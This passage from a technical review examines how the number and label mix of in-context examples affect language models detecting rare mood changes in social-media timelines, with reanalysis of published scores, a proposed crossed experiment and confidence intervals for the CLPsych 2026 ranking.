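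Later methods replace "N/A" with something closer to the task. Domain-context calibration, introduced in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023), uses random words drawn from the task's own texts. Batch calibration, which *TriCalRAG* (2026) tests on diagnosing faults in computer systems, averages the model's predictions over a batch of unlabelled texts and treats the average as the bias. On a batch where 3% of posts are events, even a perfect model's average would be 3%, so the method would treat the rarity of events as bias. Correcting for it would multiply the odds of an event by 32, which would raise a post's probability from 10% to 78%.

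These methods are also harder to apply to timelines. If a researcher replaces the current post with "N/A" but keeps the earlier posts, the input still has content, since weeks of worsening mood are evidence of an escalation. If the researcher removes the earlier posts too, the test prompt no longer resembles the real one. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, notes that contextual and domain-context calibration already perform poorly on tasks with several sentences when they estimate the bias inaccurately.

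One way around this is to use labelled data. Tan and colleagues trained a small network that uses the surprise at each example's label to predict how much to adjust each label's probability. Average accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points for the smaller Qwen model and 3.5 for the larger. But training the network requires labelled examples, and labelled events are scarce in this field.

### When every example has the same label

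An ideal observer would still consider events possible after seeing a few examples without any. If the observer starts with every event rate equally likely and then sees *k* events among *n* examples, the expected event rate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This gives 20% after one event in eight examples and 10% after none. Even at 10%, clear evidence in a post could outweigh the prior.

Some language models react much more strongly. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions. In the main task, the models label a short description as "dog" or "cat" after seeing labelled examples such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog". Without examples, the Pythia, Llama and Qwen models that Liu checked were right 90% to 100% of the time. Liu then gave all six models eight examples, either with balanced labels or with every label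 "cat", and measured accuracy on descriptions of dogs.

| Model | Balanced labels | All eight labels "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 53% | 0% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 56% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 51% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 60% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 70% | 1% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 86% | 0% |

The largest model recognised 42% of the dogs when seven of the eight example labels were "cat", but none when all eight were. Adding more "cat" examples did not help, as the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model still scored 0% with 16. Accuracy collapsed similarly on three other tasks with opposite labels, such as "hot" and "cold". With four possible labels, leaving "dog" out of the examples cut its probability by a factor of 1.6 to 9.4, compared with a balanced prompt.

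At a 3% event rate, 78% of random eight-example prompts would have only "no event" labels, the same one-sided mix that caused the collapse. A team using such a prompt could conclude that a model cannot recognise events, when the examples have suppressed its ability to do so. Liu's measurements inside the 1-billion-parameter Llama model support this possibility. The middle layers encoded "dog" correctly in nearly every case, but later layers replaced it with "cat".

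A single corrective example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last, just before the description to be labelled, but had no effect when it came first. This is hard to reconcile with an ideal observer. Even if the observer suspected that the task was always to answer "cat", one counterexample anywhere in the list would disprove that theory.

Liu suggests adding one correctly labelled example of a different class at the end of the prompt. The 100% accuracy is for descriptions of dogs only, so it is equivalent to recall on events and does not show how many cats the model then called dogs. GPT-3's response to a final negative review suggests that, when events are rare, ending the prompt with an event could produce many false alarms. A fair test of this remedy would report the false-positive rate as well as recall, and would also try ordinary posts in the last position.

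The collapse may be less severe in current timeline systems. Liu's prompts are bare lists of descriptions and labels, while prompts for timeline tasks usually define every label. In one instruction-trained Llama model, using the chat format it was trained on reduced the gap between balanced and one-sided prompts to 18 percentage points. In an instruction-trained Qwen model, the chat format reversed the pattern. No model in the study had more than 8 billion parameters, though several systems tested on timelines are that size or smaller.

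Prompts that include every label can also skew predictions. In Dikaios and colleagues' experiments, Phi-4-mini gave nearly all sentence pairs the same label with up to five examples, even when the prompt had one example of each label. Contextual calibration only partly corrects the skew, raising the Pythia model's accuracy with one-sided prompts from 0% to 60%.

### How a larger budget can increase the imbalance

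Researchers who want to avoid prompts without events can guarantee each label one example and draw the rest at random. Baklouti, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *PRiSM*, analyse this procedure for models that classify images by comparing them with text. Let *C* be the number of labels, *K* the average number of examples per label, and π<sub>*c*</sub> the natural frequency of label *c*. Of the *KC* examples, *C* are guaranteed and the other (*K* − 1)*C* follow the natural frequencies, so the expected share of label *c* is

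$$\frac{1}{K}\times\frac{1}{C} + \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\pi_c$$

With one example per label, the mix is uniform. As *K* grows, the first term shrinks and the mix approaches the natural frequencies. The table applies the formula to two labels and a 3% event rate. Its last column assumes that the model uses the expected mix as its prior, and gives the event probability the model would assign to a post that is actually equally likely to be an event or not.

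| Examples in total | Expected events | Event share | Model's probability when the true probability is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 27% | 0.92 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 15% | 0.85 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 9% | 0.76 |
| 32 | 1.9 | 6% | 0.67 |

Going from 2 examples to 32 adds, on average, less than one event and more than 29 ordinary posts. If the alarm threshold stays at a probability of 0.5, longer prompts will produce fewer alarms. Recall will fall and precision will probably rise, even if the model has learned nothing more about events. A graph of F1 against the number of examples would not separate this shift from any real learning.

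Baklouti and colleagues simulated the procedure on satellite images with very uneven class frequencies. The average gap between the most and least common classes was 5 examples at *K* = 2, 14.5 at *K* = 4 and 71 at *K* = 16. They then compared methods for adapting an image classifier to new classes. The table shows mean accuracy over ten datasets as *K* rises from 4 to 16.

| Method | Severe imbalance | Nearly balanced |
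|---|---|---|
| LP++ | 68.3% → 66.3% | 73.3% → 76.1% |
| CoOp | 58.2% → 59.9% | 65.3% → 72.5% |
| Tip-Adapter | 49.6% → 33.3% | 63.0% → 46.0% |

LP++ shows the clearest evidence that imbalance does harm, because extra examples helped it when the classes were nearly balanced but hurt it when they were severely imbalanced. CoOp gained in both settings, but much less under severe imbalance. Tip-Adapter lost accuracy in both, so imbalance can't be the only cause of its decline. These methods use the examples to adjust a classifier instead of placing them in a prompt. The label proportions are calculated the same way for language-model prompts, but the losses may differ in size.

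The drift towards natural frequencies can sometimes help. In the *PRiSM* experiments, the class frequencies of the test images were unrelated to those of the examples, so a classifier gained nothing by learning the examples' mix. A detector working on real timelines would benefit from the right prior, so Xu and colleagues advise matching the label mix in the prompt to the target population. At a 3% event rate, though, a matched prompt needs about 33 examples to include one event, while a balanced prompt of similar length would include 16 and show far more of what events look like. A team with access to the model's probabilities can use the balanced prompt and correct the odds afterwards, preferably with a prior measured on labelled posts. Without those probabilities, the team has to compromise between including more events and keeping the event rate realistic.

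## Experiments that vary the number of examples

Ali and colleagues measured how macro-F1 changes when the prompt contains zero, one or three example timelines. They tested five open-weight models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on five datasets. They tested each model in its ordinary public version, which is already trained to follow instructions, and in a version they trained further on timelines with a method they call LiFT.

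Three of the datasets are TalkLife, Reddit and Change My View. The fourth, AnnoMI, contains counselling transcripts labelled by whether the client speaks for changing a habit, speaks against it, or does neither. The fifth, Longitudinal Rumour Stance, contains Twitter timelines about rumours, labelled for switches in stance.

LiFT trains a model in three stages of increasing difficulty, using AnnoMI with one example in each prompt, then the rumour data with two, then TalkLife with three. It freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones. Every token also carries a signal for its place in the timeline and its distance from the current post. One part of the training objective makes the model predict the label from the earlier posts alone, and another gives extra weight to predictions that are hard for the model. Ali and colleagues trained on 80% of these three datasets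 and tested on the rest. They used Reddit and Change My View only for testing.

The table gives macro-F1 averaged over the five models. The second column is the score for always giving the commonest label.

| Dataset | Constant | Ordinary, 0 / 1 / 3 examples | LiFT, 0 / 1 / 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnnoMI | about 0.21 | 0.292 / 0.341 / 0.357 | 0.389 / 0.479 / 0.517 |
| Rumour stance | 0.33 to 0.37 | 0.332 / 0.342 / 0.327 | 0.428 / 0.486 / 0.504 |
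| TalkLife | 0.305 | 0.158 / 0.125 / 0.186 | 0.267 / 0.277 / 0.318 |
| Reddit | 0.291 | 0.197 / 0.252 / 0.251 | 0.289 / 0.339 / 0.361 |
| Change My View | 0.49 (or 0.46) | 0.494 / 0.509 / 0.516 | 0.540 / 0.569 / 0.590 |

LiFT beat the ordinary version in 72 of the 75 combinations of model, dataset and number of examples, tied in one and lost in two. Adding three examples to the prompt raised the overall average by 0.03 for the ordinary models and by 0.075 for the LiFT models. Ali and colleagues take the difference as evidence that LiFT makes better use of examples. It may also arise because every LiFT training prompt contained at least one example, so a prompt with none is unfamiliar to these models. On TalkLife, LiFT's average is highest with three examples, the number used in its training prompts for that dataset.

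### What the baselines add

The gains look smaller when compared with the baselines. On TalkLife, none of the 15 scores from ordinary models is higher than the score of a classifier that always answers "none". The highest of the 15 is 0.304, from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with three examples. The next table counts the scores that exceed this classifier's by more than 0.01, assuming an event rate of 2.9% for Change My View.

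| Dataset | Ordinary | LiFT |
|---|---|---|
| TalkLife | 0 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Reddit | 2 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Change My View | 6 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

LiFT clearly helps, but in 18 of these 45 cases its models still score no better, or barely better, than a classifier that finds no events. These cases include some of the largest gains. With no examples, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model rose from 0.029 to 0.298 on TalkLife, which is still just below the score for finding no events. LiFT's best TalkLife score is 0.378. The small neural network that Tsakalidis and colleagues built for the task scored 0.580, also with 400 timelines for training and 100 for testing in each fold.

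All six of the ordinary models' successes on Change My View come from the two larger Qwen models. With three examples, the 32-billion-parameter model's macro-F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.71, so its F1 on events rose from at least 0.30 to at least 0.42. On Reddit, its macro-F1 rose from 0.22, below the baseline, to 0.39, well above it. These gains are the study's best signs that examples can help an ordinary model with rare events. The Change My View average of 0.516 hides the fact that the three smaller models scored below 0.49 at every number of examples.

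The other two datasets need different baselines because their labels are more evenly spread. Ali and colleagues' statistics suggest that 42% to 50% of the rumour posts are switches. A coin flip would score about 0.50 there, as much as the LiFT models averaged with three examples. The AnnoMI baseline is inferred from repeated scores. Without examples, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and both versions of the Llama model all scored 0.207, which is what a model would score by always giving the same label if 45% of utterances had that label. The smallest OLMo model scored 0.178 with zero, one and three examples, so its answers apparently didn't change with the prompt. That score fits a model that always gives a label found on 36% of utterances.

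### Scores that silence cannot explain

A model that misses every event but labels ordinary posts correctly gets the same score as the constant classifier. Scores far below that must come from errors on ordinary posts. The model either labels too many of these posts as events or gives answers that the scoring program can't read as a label.

With one example, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 0.008 on TalkLife. To score so low, it must have labelled only about 1% of ordinary posts correctly. Labelling every post a switch would score 0.03, and labelling every post an escalation would score 0.065, so the model more likely gave unreadable answers than wrong labels.

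The same model's scores on the rumour data, 0.12 to 0.13 at every number of examples, also suggest that some of its answers were invalid. With two labels, a macro-F1 of 0.125 means that at most one answer in seven is right, whatever the balance of the labels. If all the answers were valid, reversing them would give a classifier that is right at least 86% of the time. A model that can tell the labels apart that well is unlikely to consistently choose the wrong one.

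For less extreme scores, macro-F1 can't show whether a model gives unreadable answers or labels too many posts as events. Suppose one model gives no readable answer for 76% of TalkLife posts and answers "none" for the rest. Its macro-F1 would be about 0.125. Suppose a second model always uses the right format but labels 94% of posts as events, split evenly between switches and escalations, without regard to the text. It would also score about 0.125, which is the ordinary models' average with one example. The first model needs a better output format or scoring program, and the second needs to label fewer posts as events.

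Results from ordinary fine-tuning on the same data also suggest a formatting problem. When Ali and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model without LiFT's additions, it scored 0.05 to 0.07 on TalkLife. A model trained on posts that are mostly labelled "none" would normally learn at least to answer "none" and score about 0.30. Removing any one of LiFT's main components, such as the time signals or the ordering of the stages, also lowered the score to between 0.05 and 0.06. It seems more likely that the model stopped producing usable labels than that it got worse at reading mood, because removing one component that helped it read mood should remove only part of the gain, not nearly all of it.

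#### Five to nine examples

Ali and colleagues tested two of the models on Reddit and Change My View with up to nine examples.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary, 3 examples | Ordinary, 5 to 9 | LiFT, 3 examples | LiFT, 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Change My View | 0.55 | about 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.67 to 0.68 |
| Qwen 14B, Reddit | 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.38 to 0.39 |
| OLMo 7B, Change My View | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

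On Change My View, the ordinary Qwen model's macro-F1 fell from 0.55 to 0.35. If 2.9% of replies are events, the model must have given a false alarm or an unusable answer on at least 45% of ordinary replies to score 0.35. The fall can't be explained by the model no longer reporting events, because labelling every reply as ordinary would have scored about 0.49. On Reddit, the model can have labelled at most about one in eight ordinary posts correctly.

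With five examples, the LiFT version of Qwen reached a macro-F1 of 0.68, which at the same event rate corresponds to an F1 of 0.37 to 0.41 on events. The ordinary version scored best with three examples, but that score corresponds to an event F1 of only 0.12 to 0.22. LiFT did not make every model robust to long prompts: the LiFT version of OLMo lost more than 0.1 after three examples and ended close to the score of a classifier that never predicts an event.

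Ali and colleagues suggest that extra examples cause saturation or interference. The length of the examples could also contribute. A Reddit timeline averages 2,583 tokens (the word fragments that models read), so nine complete timelines would take up about 23,000 tokens and leave less room for the person's own history.

The choice of history can affect the score more than adding examples does. On Change My View, the LiFT version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 0.60 without examples when it was given the author's earlier contributions on the same topic, and 0.49 when it was given the conversation instead. With the earlier contributions, adding three examples raised the score by only 0.02.

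### Gains on the rarest label

Ali and colleagues summarise how F1 on each dataset's rarest label changed for four of the five models. The figures are averages over all five datasets and all three numbers of examples. The last column gives the number of comparisons in which recall on that label rose by a statistically significant amount.

| Model | Change in macro-F1 | Change in F1, rarest label | Recall rose |
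|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | +0.10 | −0.12 | 0 of 15 |
| OLMo 7B | +0.18 | +0.09 | 7 of 15 |
| Llama 8B | +0.06 | +0.02 | 8 of 15 |
| Qwen 14B | +0.17 | +0.19 | 8 of 15 |

Ali and colleagues report "larger gains for minority classes" in their abstract, but only Qwen gained more on the rarest label than on macro-F1. For the smallest model, the two scores moved in opposite directions. It may have predicted the rarest label often before training, with a few correct predictions, and then learned to favour the common label. In the body of the paper, Ali and colleagues write more cautiously that the smaller models' gains came more often from a better balance across labels than from higher recall on rare ones.

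These averages can't show whether LiFT improved the detection of switches on TalkLife. To determine that, readers would need precision and recall for each label on each dataset, with invalid answers counted separately.

### What changed along with the number of examples

The comparison between zero, one and three examples also varied the label mix. In the one-example template for TalkLife, half the labels are events. The three-example template has three shorter timelines with one event each, so events make up about 40% of the labels. On Change My View, the share rises from a third to about 40%. If the real prompts followed these templates, a model that matches the share of events in its prompt would predict fewer events on TalkLife and more on Change My View with three examples than with one.

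Ali and colleagues used one fixed set of examples for each number of shots. They ran every test three times, but the runs were almost identical because the examples stayed the same and the decoding method always picked the most probable token. The results therefore reflect only one set of examples per condition, and a different set might have reversed a small difference between one shot and three.

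The templates also leave some doubt about what "zero-shot" means. In them, the timeline to be classified has labels on its earlier posts and a question mark on the last, but according to the method description, the model receives no true labels for that timeline. If the real prompts did include true labels, a "zero-shot" prompt for the last post of a 37-post timeline would contain 36 labelled posts by the same person.

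### Shot counts in other tasks

Ziaei Bideh and colleagues also varied the number of examples on the 2026 CLPsych data, but for identifying elements of a person's mental state in each post, such as particular feelings or wishes, rather than for detecting changes of mood. They prompted three models to identify these elements, then trained small conventional classifiers on the results to find switches and escalations. They compared three ways of choosing examples. The first draws whole posts at random, so rare elements may be missing. The second picks the whole posts most similar to the one being judged. The third gives one, two or three short excerpts for every element, so each is represented equally.

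| Model | No examples | Random posts, 1 / 2 / 3 | Similar posts, 1 / 2 / 3 | Excerpts per element, 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 0.309 | 0.331 / 0.334 / 0.330 | 0.337 / 0.325 / 0.332 | 0.328 / 0.362 / 0.333 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.324 | 0.330 / 0.348 / 0.336 | 0.368 / 0.326 / 0.327 | 0.335 / 0.341 / 0.354 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 0.340 | 0.311 / 0.297 / 0.307 | 0.309 / 0.313 / 0.319 | 0.343 / 0.326 / 0.339 |

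The scores are F1 averaged over five runs on ten validation timelines. Most differences are small, and only Gemma with excerpts improved at every step. Adding whole posts, whether random or similar, lowered the largest model's score by 0.02 to 0.04, while adding excerpts changed it by less than 0.02. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label mix, because an excerpt is also shorter than a post and picks out the evidence.

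The models predicted too many elements. The validation posts contain 292, and one Gemma run predicted 555. Even if those 555 included every true element, precision would be only 53%. The excerpts used as examples might encourage over-prediction, because they always show an element that is present and never a post that lacks it. Comparing the number of predictions with and without excerpts would show whether they do.

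#### Unreadable answers

In Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, the number of unreadable answers changes with the number of examples. They gave five models 200 news articles to sort into four topics, with zero to eight examples. The test set is close to balanced, with 21.5% to 29% of articles in each class, so the results say nothing direct about rare events. For Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, they scored the same answers with two versions of the program that extracts the label:

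| Examples | Unreadable, original program | Macro-F1, original program | Macro-F1, corrected program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.542 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.304 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 76% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

With the corrected program, two examples give the worst results, and using five recovers slightly more than half of the loss. The original program had made five look like the worst choice by far. At most 2% of answers remained unreadable after the correction.

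The cause of the effect is less clear than its size. Dwivedi and Soni attribute it to long answers that give the label within a sentence, and their typical example ends in "World". But the original program, as printed in the paper, searches for the label anywhere in the answer, so it would have found the label in that example.

They suggest that scores dip at two examples because a few examples lead the model to reason about them instead of simply answering. The dip could also be due to missing topics, since a prompt with one, two or three examples can't include all four, and those left out might have become less likely answers. Under either explanation, scores should recover somewhat with five and eight examples. Neither explanation fits every model, since the score of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rose from 0.53 to 0.86 with a single example and fell back to 0.55 with eight. The scores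 of Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini changed much less, and all their answers were readable.

On a rare-event task, unreadable answers would mostly affect ordinary posts because there are more of them. The F1 for "no event" would fall sharply, and a reader who saw only macro-F1 might assume that the model had started raising too many false alarms.

#### Up to 128 examples

More examples can help when the data are balanced. *Seeing the Unseen* tests models with 0 to 128 examples on advertisements for illegal goods and services, and averages the results over ten random draws. In the two-class version, where half the texts are illicit, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved steadily up to 32 examples and then levelled off. In the version with 13 equally common classes, performance was still rising at 128 examples.

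Even here, the label mix changes with the number of examples. Two random examples from a balanced two-class pool share a label half the time, but eight all share one less than 1% of the time. With 13 classes, a random prompt of 16 examples misses between three and four classes on average, a prompt of 32 misses one, and a prompt of 128 misses almost none. Better coverage could explain some of the gain, but probably not most of it. In a separate test that left one illicit category at a time out of the examples, performance on the omitted category fell by less than 6% for more than half of the categories.

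The plateau at 32 examples doesn't necessarily apply to rare events either. A prompt with 32 random examples from the balanced pool contains about 16 illicit texts. At a 3% event rate, a prompt would need more than 500 random examples to contain as many events.

#### Many rare event types

*Event Detection with a Context-Aware Encoder and LoRA* (Al Monsur, Bommisetty and Kim, 2026) uses much less balanced data. It tests models on MAVEN, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 168 types of event, a few of them common and many rare. An event here is something the text describes, such as a warning, and the model must find the word that expresses it and name the type.

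| Model | Micro-F1, no examples | Micro-F1, with examples | Macro-F1, no examples | Macro-F1, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 36.1% | 64.0% | 24.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 33.2% | 61.9% | 22.8% | 53.0% |
| Gemma, 8 billion | 34.8% | 61.3% | 23.0% | 51.5% |

The published precision and recall cast doubt on the apparent result that macro-F1 rose slightly more than micro-F1, which would mean that rare types benefited at least as much as common ones. With examples, each model's macro-F1 is within 0.02 percentage points of the harmonic mean of its average precision and average recall (the "F1 of averages"), although the paper defines macro-F1 as the mean of the F1 scores. Without examples, the two do not match. Llama's average precision was 51.4% and its average recall was 46.2%, which would give an F1 of averages of 48.6%, but its reported macro-F1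 was 24.1%. If the published precision and recall are right, examples raised Llama's F1 of averages by 5 or 6 points, compared with a rise of 30 points in its reported macro-F1.

The rise in micro-F1 does not depend on this choice, but it also has more than one possible cause. The prompt with examples refers to a list of event types, while the printed prompt without examples names none. A model that has to guess the names of 168 labels will get many wrong even when it understands the text. Al Monsur and colleagues also report the best configuration for each model, which tends to raise the score of whichever condition had more variants.

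### Crossing the number of examples with their label mix

An experiment that separates these causes has to vary the number of examples and the share of events independently. Wang and colleagues' picture study kept the mix balanced and varied the number, and Xu and colleagues' medical study kept the number fixed and varied the mix. A crossed design does both on the same test posts. The cells of this table give the number of events in each prompt:

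| Examples in total | 12.5% events | 25% events | 50% events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 32 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The share of events changes along each row while the number of examples stays fixed, and each column adds examples from top to bottom at a constant share. The three prompts on the diagonal from bottom left to top right each contain four events, with 28, 12 and 4 ordinary posts respectively. All three comparisons are needed because changing the number of examples, the number of events or the share of events always changes at least one of the other two.

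The draws should be nested to reduce noise. For each draw, the researcher picks 16 events and 28 ordinary posts at random and fixes the order of each group. Every cell then takes as many as it needs from the start of each group. The three prompts on the diagonal therefore contain the same four events, so any difference between them comes from the ordinary posts. Ten draws without overlap require 160 labelled events. TalkLife has enough switch posts for that, but the 2026 contest data almost certainly do not, so draws from a small dataset would have to share events.

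The experiment also needs to vary the order of the examples, since some models predict the last label in the prompt too often and others too rarely. Three orders are enough to detect a large effect: an event last, an ordinary post last, and a random order. Nine cells, ten draws and three orders give 270 prompts, and a prompt without examples brings the total to 271. Running them all on 1,000 test posts takes 271,000 classifications, which is manageable for the small models that most timeline studies use. A team with less computing time could drop the middle row and column and still compare the extremes of both number and mix.

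Everything else should stay fixed:

- The test posts are the same in every cell and have a realistic event rate, so all cells share the same baselines. They come from people who do not appear in the examples.
- The history of the person being judged has the same length in every cell, short enough to fit beside 32 examples.
- The instruction, the label definitions and the program that reads the answers do not change.

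When each example is a whole timeline, labelling only its last post is simplest. A researcher who labels more posts has to control the share of events among labelled posts instead of among examples.

For every prompt, the researcher records true and false positives and negatives, and counts unreadable answers separately for events and ordinary posts. Suppose that, in a prompt with eight examples, increasing the share of events from 12.5% to 50% raises recall from 0.5 to 0.7 and the false-positive rate from 2% to 6%. The model may simply have become more likely to label any post an event. If increasing the number of examples from 8 to 32, with the share of events held at 25%, raises recall by the same amount and leaves the false-positive rate at 2%, the model has become better at telling events from ordinary posts.

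Keeping the mix of examples constant doesn't guarantee that the model will flag posts equally readily, because it may follow the mix more closely after 32 examples than after eight. If the model's probabilities are available, the researcher can correct for this by using separate labelled posts to choose a threshold for each prompt that flags 2% of ordinary posts, and then comparing recall on the test set. If the differences in recall between conditions disappear, the examples only shifted the model's effective threshold for flagging posts.

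One more condition would measure the effect of prompt length. It would add 24 unlabelled posts to the prompts with eight examples, to make them as long as the prompts with 32. If performance falls as much as it does with 24 additional labelled posts, the labels did not cause the drop.

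## How uncertain a score is when positives are few

Suppose that adding examples to a prompt raises a classifier's recall from 0.5 to 0.7. If the test set has 20 events, the classifier has found 14 of them instead of 10, a difference that chance alone could explain. Recall is the share of events that the classifier finds, so its uncertainty depends on how many events the test set contains. Adding 10,000 ordinary posts would make the false-positive rate much more certain but wouldn't make recall any more certain.

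### Intervals for recall

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of tests. For a classifier that finds a share *p̂* of *n* events, the Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, contains every true recall *p* that satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \leq z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Squaring both sides and solving for *p* gives the two ends of the interval:

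$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Wilson's interval runs from 30% to 70% for 10 of 20 events, and from 48% to 85% for 14 of 20. The simpler textbook interval, which replaces *p* with *p̂* under the first square root, works badly with so few events. For 22 of 24, it runs from 81% to 103%, while Wilson's runs from 74% to 98%. For 21 of 21, it has no width, while Wilson's runs from 85% to 100%.

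If a classifier's true miss rate is *m*, its chance of finding all *n* events is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance drops to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A classifier that finds all *n* events could therefore still have a miss rate of about 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three".

| Events in the test | Interval for recall if the classifier finds 80% | Miss rate still possible if it finds all | 3/*n* |
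|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 58% to 92% | 14% | 15% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 3.0% | 3% |
| 400 | 76% to 84% | 0.75% | 0.75% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many events.

The rule also applies to false alarms, where *n* is the number of ordinary posts. In the earlier calculation for ChatGPT messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, half of all alarms were correct at a false-positive rate of 1 in 2,500. To show that a detector's false-positive rate is no higher than that, a test would need about 7,500 ordinary messages with no false alarms, though ordinary messages are easy to find.

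### Opposite errors behind the same F1

The change-detection task of the 2026 CLPsych contest, which had ten test users, shows how much these intervals matter. Zhyrko and colleagues tried both Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, prompted with five examples, and XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. XGBoost used the text of each post, its difference from the previous post, and simple features such as the number of exclamation marks. To keep XGBoost from always predicting "no change", they gave the rare positive examples up to 20 times the normal weight in training.

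The Llama model had a recall of 0.762 and a precision of 0.302 on switches, and a recall of 0.917 and a precision of 0.393 on escalations. XGBoost had a recall of 0.238 and a precision of 0.455 on switches. The combined scores were 0.442 for the Llama model and 0.327 for XGBoost.

Turning these rates into counts requires the number of switches in the test set, which was inferred earlier to be 21. Further checks support that number. Among totals below 80, only 21, 42 and 63 can produce a recall of 0.238. With 42 switches, the Llama model would have raised about 106 alarms, more than the 94 posts in the 2025 test set. With 21, the precisions also match whole numbers of alarms, with 16 of 53 correct for Llama and 5 of 11 for XGBoost. The total is still inferred from rounded scores, as are the counts in the next table, which adds two systems from Ziaei Bideh and colleagues.

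An interval for F1 takes one more step. Let *J* be the number of true positives divided by the number of posts that are events, alarms or both:

$$J = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

*J* is a proportion, so Wilson's formula gives an interval for it, and the second equation converts both ends to F1. The brackets show 95% intervals, which assume that posts are independent.

| System, switches only | Found | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
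|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhyrko and colleagues, Llama | 16 | 5 | 37 | 0.76 (0.55–0.89) | 0.30 | 0.43 (0.30–0.57) |
| Zhyrko and colleagues, XGBoost | 5 | 16 | 6 | 0.24 (0.11–0.45) | 0.45 | 0.31 (0.15–0.54) |
| Ziaei Bideh and colleagues, second system | 8 | 13 | 8 | 0.38 (0.21–0.59) | 0.50 | 0.43 (0.26–0.63) |
| Ziaei Bideh and colleagues, third system | 15 | 6 | 31 | 0.71 (0.50–0.86) | 0.33 | 0.45 (0.31–0.59) |

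The first and third rows have the same F1, 16/37, but the Llama model found twice as many switches and raised more than four times as many false alarms. A moderator with time to read 53 flagged posts might want the Llama model, and one who could read only 16 would want the other.

The two detectors that Zhyrko and colleagues built also fail in opposite ways. The data are sufficient to show this because the detectors' recall intervals do not overlap, although their F1 intervals overlap almost completely. XGBoost's least certain score is its precision, which is calculated from 11 alarms and has an interval of 21% to 72%.

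If the test set had 94 posts, as in 2025, the Llama model wrongly flagged about half of the ordinary posts. Its prompt may be part of the reason, since two of the five examples contain a switch. On the same assumption, flagging every post would give an F1 of 0.37 on switches, higher than XGBoost's 0.31.

### What the 2026 ranking can show

The contest had 18 teams and three baselines from the organisers. The combined score averages post-level and timeline-level F1. The table lists the first eight entries and some of the others.

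| Entry | Combined score |
|---|---|
| USAI | 0.600 |
| CtbuY | 0.588 |
| JNLP | 0.580 |
| Ziaei Bideh and colleagues | 0.572 |
| Organisers' fine-tuned TempoFormer | 0.572 |
| Hwang and colleagues | 0.554 |
| Codezone Research Group | 0.553 |
| Aurevia | 0.484 |
| Zhyrko and colleagues | 0.442 |
| Buyanov and colleagues | 0.372 |
| Organisers' zero-shot Llama 3.1 8B | 0.272 |

TempoFormer is a neural network designed to track changes in time-ordered text. Only three teams beat it, the best by 0.028.

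That margin is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The best system from Ziaei Bideh and colleagues has an F1 interval of 0.31 to 0.59 on switches and 0.57 to 0.83 on escalations. If the errors on the two labels are independent, the mean of the two scores is uncertain by about 0.10 in either direction. The timeline-level half of the combined score comes from the same predictions on the same ten people, so including it probably doesn't reduce the uncertainty much.

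One more correct alarm could have moved this team to third, just behind CtbuY. Suppose a user's timeline contained two switches, and the system found one and raised no false alarm. Finding the other would have raised that user's F1 from 0.67 to 1 and the system's combined score from 0.572 to 0.586.

The results of Ziaei Bideh and colleagues also show directly how much a score can change with the choice of users. They set aside ten of the 30 training users to compare designs before submitting. Their second system scored 0.379 on those ten users and 0.472 on the ten test users, while their third fell from 0.639 to 0.572. Both systems had more training data for the official test, which may explain part of the second system's rise but not the third's fall. That fall is probably partly due to selection, because the team had chosen the third system's design for its high score on the first ten users.

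The scores of the top seven entries span 0.047. Seven equally good systems would spread that far on average if chance shifted each score independently with a standard deviation of only 0.017, so the ranking is little evidence that any of the seven is better than another. The gap between seventh and eighth place is larger, at 0.069, and the leaders are clearly better than the zero-shot baseline.

The five-shot Llama model also scored 0.17 above that baseline, which used a Llama model of the same version and size. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the five examples may not have caused it, because the two teams wrote different prompts.

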